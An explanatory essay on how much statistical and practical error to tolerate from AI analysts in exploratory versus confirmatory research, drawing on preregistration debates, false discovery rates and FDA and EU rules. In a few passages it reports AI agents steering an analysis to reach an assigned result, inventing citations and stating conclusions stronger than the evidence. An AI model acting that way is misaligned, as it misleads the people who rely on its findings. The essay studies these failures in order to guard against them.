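# How much error to allow an AI in exploratory and in confirmatory work

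## Exploration, confirmation and the errors each can make

In exploratory work, researchers look for hypotheses worth testing and make choices based on the data as they go. In confirmatory work, they test a hypothesis fixed beforehand, using data that did not suggest it. AI systems now do a lot of both and make errors in both. An error tolerance is the highest rate of a named kind of error that the people responsible will accept at a given stage of the work.

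Suppose a hospital has an AI analyst (an AI system that chooses and runs analyses and states conclusions from data) search five years of patient records overnight, unsupervised. It proposes and tests 1,000 hypotheses about drugs that might be linked to kidney injury, and sends the chief pharmacist only the best one: patients on a certain pair of drugs had more kidney injuries, with a p-value of 0.001. The pharmacist, who doesn't see the other 999 hypotheses, has to decide whether to stop doctors prescribing the pair. A p-value is the probability of data at least this extreme if there were no effect, so 0.001 looks like strong evidence. But if all 1,000 hypotheses were false and the tests were independent, there would still be a 63% chance of at least one p-value that low.

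The hospital is invented, but the overnight search is realistic enough. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) presents HypAgent, a system that takes a dataset and an outcome and looks for many hypotheses at once. The paper's ethics statement describes the output as candidates for further investigation, not recommendations. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a computational biologist used an AI system to check many broad hypotheses against genetic data. The biologist found the negative results useful too, because they helped to decide what to pursue, and compared the job to supervising an early-stage graduate student.

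Such a biologist wastes a follow-up analysis on a false lead. The pharmacist's result is decision-bearing, meaning someone will act on it without another independent check, so a false result changes what patients receive.

### Why the data that suggested a hypothesis cannot also test it

The distinction is much older than AI. *The Creativity-Verification Cycle in Psychological Science* (Wagenmakers, Dutilh and Sarafoglou, 2018) traces it back through the nineteenth century. The English scholar William Whewell pictured discovery as a leap to the top of a staircase and checking as a walk back down, one step at a time. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wanted what he called "predesignation", in which the researcher poses the hypothesis as a question before making the observations that will test it, then records failures as honestly as successes.

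Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist best known for studying how chess players think, applied the idea to statistical tests in 1956. Zwaan, the journal editor who accepted the English translation, reports in *Back to the Future* (2014) that other authors had cited the original only twice in almost sixty years. De Groot argued that a researcher who explores a dataset, trying one thing after another and keeping whatever looks interesting, will pick up patterns that are there by accident along with those that are real.

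De Groot explained this with a die, and the numbers here are added for illustration. If a fair die is rolled 60 times, the chance that the four comes up 16 times or more is 3.4%, so a person who suspected the four beforehand would have some reason to distrust the die if that happened. A person who waits for the results and picks the most frequent face has had six chances, and the probability that some face reaches 16 is about 20%. Testing that face on the same 60 rolls still gives 3.4%, which is wrong, and no further work on those rolls can correct it. Sixty new rolls would provide a valid test, because the earlier rolls don't influence them and the chosen face again has a 3.4% chance of reaching 16. An analyst with only one dataset can get the same protection from held-out data, a portion the analyst can't access until the hypothesis and the analysis are final.

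In the translated article *The meaning of “significance” for different types of research*, De Groot (2014) says researchers may run statistical tests while they explore, so long as they realise that the tests "do not have evidential impact". According to a profile in The Low Countries (2024), he considered exploration preliminary work, virtually useless unless a precise hypothesis and a test followed.

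John Tukey, the American statistician who made exploratory data analysis a subject in its own right, was a good deal warmer about it. Tukey thought that finding the question often matters more than finding the answer. He also thought that neither kind of work could stand in for the other: "To try to replace either by the other is madness", in the line that grasshoppermouse (2018), in *Data dredging is the Dionysian soul of science*, quotes. (Not everyone accepts the opposition: a statistician's blog post, *“Exploratory data analysis” and “confirmatory data analysis” are the same thing* (2025), treats both as ways of checking models.)

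The argument regained prominence when psychologists found that many of their published results could not be replicated. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) cites the best-known figures, from a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, and 36% of the repetitions did. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues had already identified a likely cause in *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research* (2012). Psychologists almost never committed to a method of analysis before seeing the data, so they could adjust the method until it gave the result they wanted, and reviewers had almost no way to tell how much they had adjusted it.

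Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, call exploratory work postdiction and confirmatory work prediction. They describe testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it as circular reasoning. People do this without meaning to. Their example is a biomedical researcher who predicts that a treatment will "improve health", sees a benefit in one of five health outcomes, and sincerely concludes that this outcome was what mattered all along.

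Nosek and colleagues add that a p-value below 0.05 means something very different when it comes from the only test anyone ran than when it comes from one of 20, 200 or 2,000. Even an honest count of the tests is incomplete, because it leaves out the analyses an analyst might have run if the data had looked different. The analyst might have excluded different patients, adjusted for different variables or defined the outcome differently. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named this problem the garden of forking paths.

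An AI analyst can try each way of analysing a dataset with little effort. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two AI agents the same American health survey. They told agent A to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and agent B to find no relation. Both agents had to keep to choices that an epidemiologist could defend, and each got the result it was told to find. Agent A reported a drop of 0.045 points on a depression questionnaire for every 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, with a p-value of 0.0006. Agent B reported a change of essentially zero, with a p-value of 0.855.

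The two results are less contradictory than they look. On agent A's scale, agent B's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes agent A's estimate. Agent B had found an analysis too imprecise to detect an effect that small. But this hardly helps a reader who receives only one of the two reports, and Fa and Culjak seem right to conclude that an agent's finding from such data is a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

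The same thing happens in studies of AI systems. Vaccaro ran a simulation to test whether language models show anchoring, the human habit of shifting an estimate towards an arbitrary number. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and data handling, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked several models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robustness check.

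### Preregistration

Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, the data and the analysis before anyone can know the result. The record must be dated and permanent, so that nobody can change it without leaving a trace. *Practical routes to preregistration* adds that it may stay private for a while but must eventually be open to scrutiny. Researchers usually post it to an independent registry. Preregistration does not limit exploration. An analysis outside the plan is still legitimate, and the reader can see that it was not preregistered.

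For work with AI, the record has to cover more. Vaccaro proposes a template for experiments in which AI agents are the subjects, where researchers record the exact model version, the settings, the full text of the prompts, and how many prompts and models they tried first. Someone who tried fifteen versions of a prompt before registering one has done nothing wrong, but may have chosen the version that happened to give the expected pattern.

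It is harder to say how much preregistration helps. Nosek and colleagues thought the theoretical case was strong, but granted that there was not yet enough experimental evidence that preregistered findings are easier to reproduce. Vaccaro cites later studies in which preregistered work reports smaller effects and more null results. We would expect this if preregistration reduces bias, but researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful in other ways. Researchers also don't always follow their plans. Wagenmakers and colleagues cite a comparison of clinical trial protocols with the published articles, which found that 62% of the trials had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that valid inference does not require preregistration.

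### The statistical errors, with numbers

We can count the errors if we assume that 100 of the hospital's 1,000 hypotheses are true, though in practice nobody would know this number.

A false positive, or Type I error, is a report of an effect that does not exist. The significance level, or alpha, is the highest probability of a false positive that the analyst allows for a test. At the common level of 0.05, the 900 false hypotheses yield about 45 false positives. A false negative, or Type II error, is a failure to detect an effect that does exist. Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a stated size. With a power of 80%, a common target, the AI finds 80 of the 100 real effects and misses 20.

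| | AI reports an effect | AI reports no effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect is there | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No effect is there | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

In the first column, 45 of the 125 effects that the AI reports are false, or 36%. The expected share of reported findings that are false is called the false discovery rate, or FDR. Here it is about seven times the 5% that people often expect from a significance level of 0.05, because so few of the hypotheses are true. If 500 of the 1,000 had been true, the same tests would have produced 400 real findings and 25 false ones, an FDR of about 6%. An AI that proposes hypotheses that are less likely to be true therefore has a higher FDR at the same significance level, even if it runs every test correctly.

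The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. When no effect is there and the tests are independent, each test has a 0.95 chance of correctly staying silent at the 0.05 level, and the chance that all of them do is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for every test. For m tests at level alpha, that makes the family-wise error rate

1 − (1 − alpha)^m.

If the treatment was useless and the five health outcomes were independent, the researcher had a 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%, chance of at least one false positive. With twenty such tests, the chance would be 64%. Outcomes in the same patients are usually correlated, which changes the figure, but for five tests at 0.05 it cannot exceed 25%. For the hospital's 900 false hypotheses, the probability is nearly 100%, so it would be unreasonable to require the overnight run to produce no false positives. Statisticians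 have methods for limiting either rate over many tests, with some loss of power.

Which error rate matters depends on how the result will be used. A team that will retest all 125 findings needs to know what share of them are false, which is the FDR. The pharmacist, who has one finding and one decision to make, needs to know whether that finding is false and whether the AI missed a danger among the 875 hypotheses it dropped. Lakens (2022), in *Tukey on decisions and conclusions*, reads Tukey as asking for low rates of both Type I and Type II error before a result counts as a conclusion. Researchers usually set alpha, the allowed Type I error rate, at 5% or 1%.

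### Mistakes that no significance level covers

All of these rates describe errors due to chance. They assume that the analyst ran the intended test on sound data and reported it correctly, which is a strong assumption for an AI analyst. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out research, lists problems that a finished-looking manuscript may hide: a comparison against a weak method, a run that nobody can reproduce, an invented citation, or a result picked afterwards from many attempts. The statistics above apply only to the last of these.

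Wrong code is the clearest case. In one round of work with *DiscoveryAgent*, the AI classed every gene whose name starts with "CD" as a paralog. Paralogs are genes that arose as copies of a common ancestor, but "CD" labels molecules found on the surface of cells and does not imply shared ancestry. The error compromised the whole round's conclusion. Other AI agents assigned to audit the work found the mistake.

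Some errors of this kind leave even less trace. For *DISCERN*, Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) built 203 life-science tasks, many with traps, and gave them to eight AI models. One task asks for the regions of the genome that carry a certain chemical mark. The mark covers broad stretches, but by default the software looks for narrow peaks. An agent that keeps the default gets a result that looks complete and no error message, but the broad stretches are in pieces and the total is too low.

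New data protect against coincidence, but not against a systematic mistake. If the hospital's AI has read a column of doses in the wrong unit, it will read the held-out records in the wrong unit too, and the false finding may pass a confirmatory test at 0.05, or even at 0.001. To catch such a mistake, the hospital needs someone to check the code, or a second analysis that does not use the same code.

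Invented citations are a separate and common problem. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that 13 language models hallucinated between 14% and 95% of their references, depending on the model, and that a search found nearly 300 published papers with at least one such reference. Newer models may well do better. A reader can catch this mistake in a minute by looking up the reference, without using any statistics.

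An AI can also recognise that a result is shaky and still draw a conclusion stronger than the evidence supports, and a reader who skips to the conclusion will not learn of the problem. Huang and colleagues looked at 425 cases in which an agent had fully recognised a problem with an analysis. In 126 of them (29.6%), the agent received only half credit on whether its conclusion reflected the problem. The share ranged from 19.4% for Claude Opus 5 to 37.8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

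The agents also made the opposite mistake. Huang and colleagues included datasets with no flaws, and the agents accepted the data in only 19 of 64 cases. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest overall score, accepted one of its eight, while Claude Opus 5 accepted five. Eight cases per model are too few to rank the models precisely, but a model can score very well overall and still raise false alarms on most of the sound data it is given.

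Each of these mistakes needs its own check, and *Kosmos* (2025) evaluates its AI research system this way. Evaluators try to reproduce claims from data analysis with their own analyses, and they check claims about the literature by searching it. They judge only whether an interpretation follows from the reported results, without running a new analysis. They can answer "unsure" in each case.

So anyone setting a tolerance has to specify which error it covers. "At most 5% errors" could limit the false positive probability of one test, the share of false findings in a list, or the share of references that do not exist. An AI could meet any one of these limits while failing the other two badly. A usable rule for the hospital might allow a 1% chance of a false positive in whatever reaches the pharmacist, and separately require a second person to have rerun the code.

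Setting the number is harder, because a stricter limit makes the AI miss more real effects. If the hospital lowers the significance level for the whole overnight run from 0.05 to 0.001, the 45 false positives drop to about one. But with the same records and effects of the same size, power drops from 80% to about 31%, so the AI misses about 69 of the 100 real effects instead of 20. That may be acceptable for a result the pharmacist will act on the same day, but for a list of leads that someone will test again anyway, it means losing most of the real effects the search was meant to find.

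## Deciding which stage a piece of work is in

The hospital may want a strict error limit for a result the pharmacist will act on and a loose one for a list of leads, but someone then has to decide which of the two a piece of work is. The word "stage" makes this harder because it mixes two questions. The first is whether the data used to test the hypothesis also helped suggest it. The second is whether someone will act on the result without another independent check.

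All four combinations of answers occur. People tend to assume that exploration is early work nobody relies on and that confirmation is late work that settles questions, which is often true.

| | Nobody will act on the result without another check | Someone will act on the result without another check |
|---|---|---|
| The data helped to suggest the hypothesis | The AI sends its 125 findings to a team that will test each one on new records. | The pharmacist stops doctors prescribing the drug pair the morning after the search. |
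| The hypothesis and the analysis came first | A student preregisters a test of whether a chatbot shows anchoring. Nobody plans to use the answer. | The hospital tests the drug pair on held-out records, and the pharmacist follows the result. |

The research team's list is ordinary exploration, and a false lead on it means one more test. But in the same search the AI also reported no effect for 875 hypotheses, 20 of which were true, and its answer on those is final because nobody plans to look at them again. So in a single exploratory run, the negative findings can be decision-bearing even when the positive ones aren't. The biologist who worked with *DiscoveryAgent* was in this position when what to pursue depended partly on negative results.

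The pharmacist who acts the next morning may be right. If another drug works just as well, switching has little downside and may prevent some kidney injuries. But the decision adds no evidence, so the hospital still doesn't know whether the drug pair harms anyone.

A false positive in the student's test does very little harm for now. But if a bank reads the thesis a year later and withdraws the chatbot from its loans desk, the same result becomes the basis for a decision, even with no new data. Someone therefore has to check how the result is being used whenever a new person or organization relies on it. The origin of the hypothesis doesn't need rechecking, because it doesn't change.

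The use of a result determines how much error is acceptable, while the origin of the hypothesis affects how much error to expect. Confusing the two can lead to the wrong tolerance. Jacobucci, in *A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory*, describes a common convention in which confirmatory work favours a low rate of false positives and exploratory work a low rate of false negatives, so exploratory researchers may use a more lenient significance level. This is sensible for the research team, which will retest everything, but it is bad advice for the pharmacist, whose exploratory finding is about to change what patients receive.

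### Did the data help to suggest the hypothesis?

The stage has to be decided for each claim and dataset, because a whole study rarely fits into one stage. Jacobucci complains that labeling entire papers as exploratory or confirmatory hides the many smaller decisions inside them. Suppose the hospital fixes a hypothesis in January, and in March the AI looks at the records and then decides to leave out patients over 80. The result is exploratory because the AI chose the analysis after seeing the data, even though the hypothesis came first.

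You also can't tell which stage a piece of work is in from the name of the statistical method. Psychologists often call machine learning exploratory and linear regression confirmatory, because a regression leaves more room for the researcher to build in a theory. Jacobucci objects that this confuses the kind of model with the way the researcher worked. An AI that runs 1,000 linear regressions and keeps the best one is doing exploratory work. Its work is confirmatory if it trains a very flexible model on one hospital's records, freezes it, and tests a single prediction on another hospital's records.

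"Cross-validated" is another ambiguous label. It can mean that the analyst set part of the data aside and tested the finished model on it, or that the analyst split the same dataset repeatedly and tested on a different part each time. Jacobucci notes that most papers recommending cross-validation to separate exploration from confirmation refer to the first method. With repeated splitting, every record is used for testing at some point, so an AI that tries fifty models and keeps the one with the best score has used all the data to choose it.

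Data can also influence an AI analyst's hypothesis before the AI opens the file. Suppose someone asks a language model for a hypothesis about vitamin D and depression, and only then gives it the American health survey that Fa and Culjak used. The model's training text may well have included papers based on that survey. If the hypothesis draws on those papers, it is partly based on the data, and testing it on the same years of the survey would be partly circular. Testing it on a later year would be safer.

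### The dispute over the distinction

Some philosophers and methodologists think the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory work is badly drawn. In *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, Feest and Devezer object that psychology's reformers define exploration by its lack of a hypothesis fixed before seeing the data, so exploration becomes whatever doesn't qualify as confirmation.

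Feest and Devezer mainly criticize a 2012 paper by Wagenmakers and colleagues, who call statistics "wonky" when a researcher runs a test on the data that inspired it. Feest and Devezer read the paper as accepting wonky tests as long as the researcher labels them exploratory. They see no reason why misusing statistics should reliably lead to discoveries, with or without a label. They also think this definition of exploration excuses selective reporting, when exploration ought to be thorough. They point out that nobody would send explorers to the Arctic without a plan or reliable equipment.

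Explorers describe their work as systematically varying the conditions of an experiment or the assumptions of a model in an area where it isn't yet clear which concepts apply. They may start from a theory or even a specific hypothesis, just as someone searching for food in unknown country already has some idea of how food looks and smells, and may come back with a wider idea of what is edible.

By this standard, the hospital's overnight search is poor exploration, even apart from the missing confirmation. The AI used whatever records the hospital happened to have and reported only one of 1,000 results. In a better search, the AI would have shown the pharmacist which drug pairs it covered, which showed nothing, and how the results changed when it used a different definition of kidney injury.

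Defenders of the distinction could reply that tolerating a careless test is different from recommending one. De Groot allowed tests during exploration only if the researcher realised that they had no evidential impact. Feest and Devezer consider the objection that the dispute is only about a word. They answer that the narrow definition does harm because it encourages researchers to explore data from an experiment designed to test a different hypothesis, and such data may have little bearing on the subject.

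Feest and Devezer seem right that exploration needs its own standards, but their criticism doesn't refute the arithmetic of De Groot's die. They set aside the question of whether a later analysis of old data can confirm a new hypothesis. They also report that Tukey, whose idea of exploration they prefer, agreed with Wagenmakers and colleagues that a confirmatory analysis has to start from a clearly stated hypothesis.

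Others doubt that preregistration can mark the boundary. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, by Devezer and colleagues, denies that valid inference needs preregistration, and a 2021 paper by Szollosi and Donkin calls the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research "misguided" in its title. Nosek and Lindsay, whom Jacobucci quotes, by contrast wrote in 2018 that preregistration "provides a clear distinction" between research that tests hypotheses and research that generates them, and that people who mistake one for the other place too much confidence in the results.

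Examples that support the doubters are easy to find. If agent B in Fa and Culjak's experiment had registered its analysis in advance, the analysis would still have been too imprecise to detect the effect, and the result would have been a preregistered null. An AI that registers the wrong software setting will follow its plan and get the wrong answer. Conversely, Feest and Devezer argue that data can confirm an honest researcher's hypothesis whether or not the researcher registered the analysis.

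Readers can't tell which researchers are honest or which AI runs came first. A dated record helps, though how well it works in practice is a separate question. Preregistration is evidence of the order of events, but it doesn't guarantee that the plan was good, and the lack of a registration doesn't prove that the data suggested the hypothesis.

Rubin and Donkin defended a bolder thesis in their 2022 paper, *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*. This could be true if, for example, the exploratory p-value were extremely low. Suppose the best of the hospital's 1,000 hypotheses had a p-value of one in a billion. If all 1,000 were false, the chance of a p-value that low anywhere in the search would be at most 1,000 times one in a billion, or one in a million. A preregistered test with a p-value of 0.04 is much weaker evidence against chance. Even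 if the AI had chosen among 40,000 analyses for each hypothesis without reporting it, that upper limit would rise only to 4%.

So a strong exploratory result can be better evidence than a weak confirmatory one, provided that someone knows roughly how large the search was. This comparison accounts only for chance. A column of doses in the wrong unit could easily produce a p-value of one in a billion, and a pharmacist who saw that number should probably suspect a data error before a drug effect.

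What remains of the distinction is enough to set a tolerance for error. It still matters whether the data helped suggest the hypothesis and how large the search was, because both change what a p-value means. But "exploratory" shouldn't be treated as a grade of quality. Jacobucci observes that exploratory research often has low standing, so researchers who want to call their work confirmatory hide their doubts about the theory or leave out changes they made to the model. A hospital that treats the exploratory label as a mark of failure can expect its staff to do the same.

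### Will anyone act on the result?

Most decisions in an analysis don't make its result decision-bearing. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, separate analytical decisions, such as which chart to draw, from final decisions that someone acts on in the real world, such as which medicine to give a patient. Only final decisions can make a result decision-bearing.

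It is less obvious what counts as an independent check. Ziadeh and Knoche reproduce a well-known ten-level scale of automation. At level 4, the computer suggests one option. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level 10 the computer acts without regard to anyone. At level 5, a pharmacist who approves a recommendation after reading only the AI's summary has nothing to compare it with, even though the hospital would probably say that a human makes the decision.

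Many of the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche discuss found automation bias, in which people trust the AI over their own judgement, while others found little or none. Until it is clearer how much people rely on AI recommendations, it seems safest to count an approval as a check only if the person could discover a mistake. That takes access to the data or another source, enough time to look, and the authority to say no.

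Whether a check is independent also depends on the kind of mistake. A second analyst with new code may catch a wrong unit but will miss an error in the records. AI can also do the checking, as when AI auditors found the "CD" mistake in *DiscoveryAgent*, but agents built on the same model may well miss the same mistakes.

### Where regulators draw the line

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a way for companies to grade the risk of an AI model they use to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The risk depends on two factors. Model influence is how much the AI's evidence contributes compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be. Companies rate each factor separately, and the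 risk rises with either.

In one of the draft's two invented examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so every participant in earlier trials spent 24 hours under observation in hospital after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who will go home after the dose. The choice will depend only on the model's output, so model influence is high. A mistake could kill someone, so decision consequence is also high, and FDA rates the model as high-risk.

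The danger in this example comes almost entirely from wrongly classing a participant as low-risk, because the reaction may then start at home, where nobody can treat it. A participant wrongly classed as high-risk only spends an unnecessary day in hospital. Nobody checks the low-risk classifications, just as nobody checks the hypotheses that the hospital's AI dropped.

Drug B is an injectable medicine that comes in multi-dose vials. An AI system checks images of every vial to see whether it contains the right volume. The wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a representative sample from each batch before releasing it. This independent check lowers the model's influence but not the harm a bad vial could do, so FDA rates the risk as medium.

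How well the sample protects patients depends on how many vials the error affects. Suppose a batch has 10,000 vials, the AI passes ten underfilled ones, and the manufacturer measures 50 vials at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten is about 5%. If a misaligned camera lets 1,000 underfilled vials through, the chance is over 99%. The sample is therefore very likely to reveal a widespread fault, but it gives a patient little protection against an occasional underfilled vial.

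FDA wants stricter performance criteria for high-risk models, described in more detail. It also has companies define the question, the model's role and the risk before planning how to show that the model can be trusted. The standards for the same algorithm can therefore depend on its use. Henderson, in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, gives the example of a model that might need only light validation if it flags manufacturing anomalies for a person to review, but a full assessment if its output supports a claim about safety.

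The draft leaves out drug discovery, the search for candidate drugs. This fits the idea that exploration can tolerate more error when someone will test the results, since a useless candidate still has to get through laboratory work and trials. If the AI discards a good candidate, nobody checks that decision later. The company then loses a product and patients lose a possible treatment, but nobody is exposed to a bad drug.

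The exclusion may not last. FDA had apparently not finalised the guidance by November 2026, and its web page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, describes it as a draft. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer had raised doubts about the future of the agency's AI plans. Henderson warns companies not to assume that discovery tools will stay out of scope, because the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) framework already covers them. In January 2026 the two agencies issued ten joint principles for AI that generates evidence in "all phases of the drug product life cycle" (FDA, 2026), though the 2025 draft had used "drug product life cycle" in a sense that excludes discovery.

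The European Union's AI Act instead goes by the purpose of the system. According to *Recital 25*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, the Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes product-oriented research on an AI system until the system is put into service or on the market. Any other AI system that may be used for research remains subject to the Act.

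A general-purpose AI that the hospital buys for its overnight search would therefore fall outside this exemption, however tentative its findings, because nobody developed it solely for research. Whether heavy duties follow depends on the kind of system and its use. The boundary is especially hard to draw in medicine. According to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, putting a system in a clinic only for technical checks with no clinical purpose may still count as development, but the line between laboratory research and real-world use is blurred. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* records requests for clearer guidance on the research exemptions, including in pre-clinical research and product development.

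Neither regulator considers whether a hypothesis came from the data when deciding if its rules apply. A hospital can therefore comply with both regulators' rules and still have an AI test a hypothesis on the same records that were used to form it.

### Questions that assign a task to a stage

The people responsible should answer these questions before the AI starts, because afterwards it is tempting to choose whichever stage suits the result.

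1. What exactly is the claim, and which data will test it?
2. Did those data, or anything published from them, influence the hypothesis or the choice of analysis? If so, the work is exploratory for that claim. If not, it is confirmatory.
3. What will someone do if the AI reports an effect, and what will they do if it reports none?
4. Before they do it, will someone make a check that could expose a mistake and stop the action? If not, that answer is decision-bearing.

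For the overnight search, the answer to question 2 is clearly yes. The pharmacist and the research team should answer questions 3 and 4, because the AI's operators may not know what others will do with the output.

In doubtful cases, the work counts as exploratory unless someone can show that the hypothesis and analysis were chosen before the data were examined. It also counts as decision-bearing unless someone can name the person or process that will check the result. The FDA similarly encourages companies to contact it early if they are unsure whether its guidance covers their use of AI. This rule will delay some sound findings for a test they didn't need. If waiting could hurt patients, the pharmacist can switch the drugs for now, record the finding as exploratory, and set a date for testing it on new records.

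## Setting a tolerance for each stage from the costs of error

Once the hospital knows what someone will do with a result, it can work out how sure that person needs to be. Say a claim has probability p of being true. Compared with doing nothing, acting on it gains B if it is true and loses C if it is false. Acting pays on average when

pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(B + C).

Suppose following up one of the AI's leads takes $1,000 of an analyst's time, and a real lead is worth $20,000 after that expense. The lead is worth following up if its chance of being real is above 1,000/21,000, or 4.8%, so the hospital should look into a lead even if it is 95% likely to be false. Now suppose the hospital changes its prescribing without checking the lead. The gain is still $20,000 if the claim is true, but a needless change costs $200,000 in more expensive drugs and retraining. The threshold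 rises to 200,000/220,000, or 91%.

Only the ratio of C to B matters, so a rough estimate is often enough. If the loss were really $100,000, the threshold would be 83%, and at $400,000 it would be 95%.

B also has to include any harm that continues if nobody acts. Suppose that, if the drug pair does damage kidneys, switching would prevent injuries that the hospital values at $2 million. The threshold for switching then falls to 9%. So a result that will drive a decision needs strong evidence only when a false positive costs much more than a missed effect.

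A claim with a middling probability of being true is usually worth testing. In the original example, the hospital gains $20,000 by adopting a true claim and loses $200,000 by adopting a false one. If the claim is as likely to be true as false, adopting it untested loses $90,000 on average, and ignoring it gains nothing. If the hospital first runs a $1,000 test with a 1% false positive rate and 90% power, and follows the result, it gains about $7,000 on average after paying for the test.

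The p in this rule is the probability that the claim is true, which a p-value doesn't give. But if the hospital knows only that a finding came from a particular list, the probability that it is true is one minus the list's false discovery rate (FDR). With a threshold of 91%, the hospital should adopt findings only from a list with an FDR below about 9%. For leads that someone will follow up, the FDR can be as high as 95%.

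### Who decides what an error costs

The formula leaves open who chooses B and C. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid choosing them. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. This is called the argument from inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when evidence falls short of proof.

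The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and let the people who will use it apply their own costs of error. He also pointed out that one hypothesis may have many uses, so no single threshold could suit them all. At the hospital, for example, if the AI reports a 30% probability that the drug pair causes kidney injury, the research team should follow it up, and the pharmacist with a 91% threshold should wait. If the AI reports only that the hypothesis is "accepted", at least one of them gets the wrong advice.

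Rudner had anticipated something like this reply and objected that settling on a probability of 30% is itself accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 30%. Jeffrey didn't agree that having a degree of belief amounts to accepting a claim about it. Jeffrey's position seems stronger, but Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), found a harder problem earlier in the work. Pathologists who looked at the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin disagreed about which of them showed tumours. Before anyone calculates a probability, a pathologist has to decide how to classify the doubtful slides. Counting them as tumours produces more false positives, and counting them as healthy tissue produces more false negatives.

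An AI analyst makes many choices of this kind. It may have to decide whether a brief rise in a blood marker counts as kidney injury, and a reader who sees only "30%" can't undo that decision. The hospital can set the final threshold itself, as Jeffrey would want, but it also needs to tell the AI which way to decide doubtful cases, or have it report the result under both definitions of kidney injury.

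Douglas doesn't think values should replace evidence. The pharmacist's fear of kidney injuries can justify acting on a 9% probability, but it isn't a reason to estimate that probability at 50%.

### From costs to significance levels

Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of the theory of Type I and Type II errors, advised in 1957 that the significance level should vary with the circumstances of each problem. Lakens (2019) quotes this advice and observes that social scientists settled on 0.05 anyway. Combined with the usual 80% power, this level implies that a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative (a 5% risk against 20%), whether or not the researchers believe that about their study.

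To replace the convention with real costs, we need to know what share of the hypotheses are true, and how much power the test loses as alpha gets smaller. If π is the share that are true, the average cost of error per hypothesis is

(1 − π) × alpha × (cost of a false positive) + π × (1 − power) × (cost of a false negative).

The best alpha minimizes this sum. Maier and Lakens argue for choosing alpha this way in *Justify Your Alpha*. Lakens and Maier (2025) work through examples with their software in *Introduction to JustifyAlpha*. They imagine a study that compares two groups of 64 people to look for a difference of half a standard deviation.

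| Assumptions | Alpha | Chance of missing a real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | 0.05 | 20% |
| Both errors cost the same; half the hypotheses are true | 0.10 | 12% |
| A false positive costs four times as much; half are true | 0.033 | 25% |
| Both errors cost the same; four in five are true | 0.25 | 5% |

In 2,000 such studies with half the hypotheses true, the conventional alpha of 0.05 leads to 50 false positives and 200 false negatives. An alpha of 0.10 leads to 100 false positives and 122 false negatives, which is 28 fewer errors in total from the same data.

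The hospital can do the same calculation with its own numbers. Suppose only 50 of the AI's 1,000 hypotheses are true. Missing a real lead costs 20 times as much as chasing a false one, but false hypotheses are 19 times as common, so the two ratios nearly cancel and the best alpha for a list of leads is again about 0.10. If the pharmacist were going to act on results from the same data without another check, each false positive would cost $200,000, and the best alpha would be about 0.0004. At that level, the study would miss about three-quarters of the real effects.

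Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, apply the idea to a textbook comparison of crop yields on three soils, which had a p-value of 0.025. If a false positive is four times as serious as a false negative, their optimal alpha is 0.0066. If the two errors are equally serious, it is 0.014, and if a false positive is a quarter as serious, it is 0.028. The result is significant only in the last case, but with a fixed alpha of 0.05 it would be significant in all three.

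They also reanalyse a study of tadpoles in lakes where managers had removed introduced trout. It compared three of these lakes with eight that had never had fish and found no significant difference (p = 0.14). With so few lakes, an alpha of 0.05 gave a 49% chance of missing even a large difference. Mudge and colleagues' best alpha for a large difference is 0.19, which makes the result significant.

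This example also shows how the method can be misused if the costs of error are set after the result is known. Mudge and colleagues describe choosing alpha after the data are collected, because the data give the best estimate of their own variability, though they want researchers to fix the smallest effect worth detecting beforehand. An analyst who already knows that the p-value is 0.14 can nearly always find a defensible set of costs that would justify an alpha above 0.14, and an AI analyst can find one in seconds, so the hospital should write down its costs before the AI opens the records.

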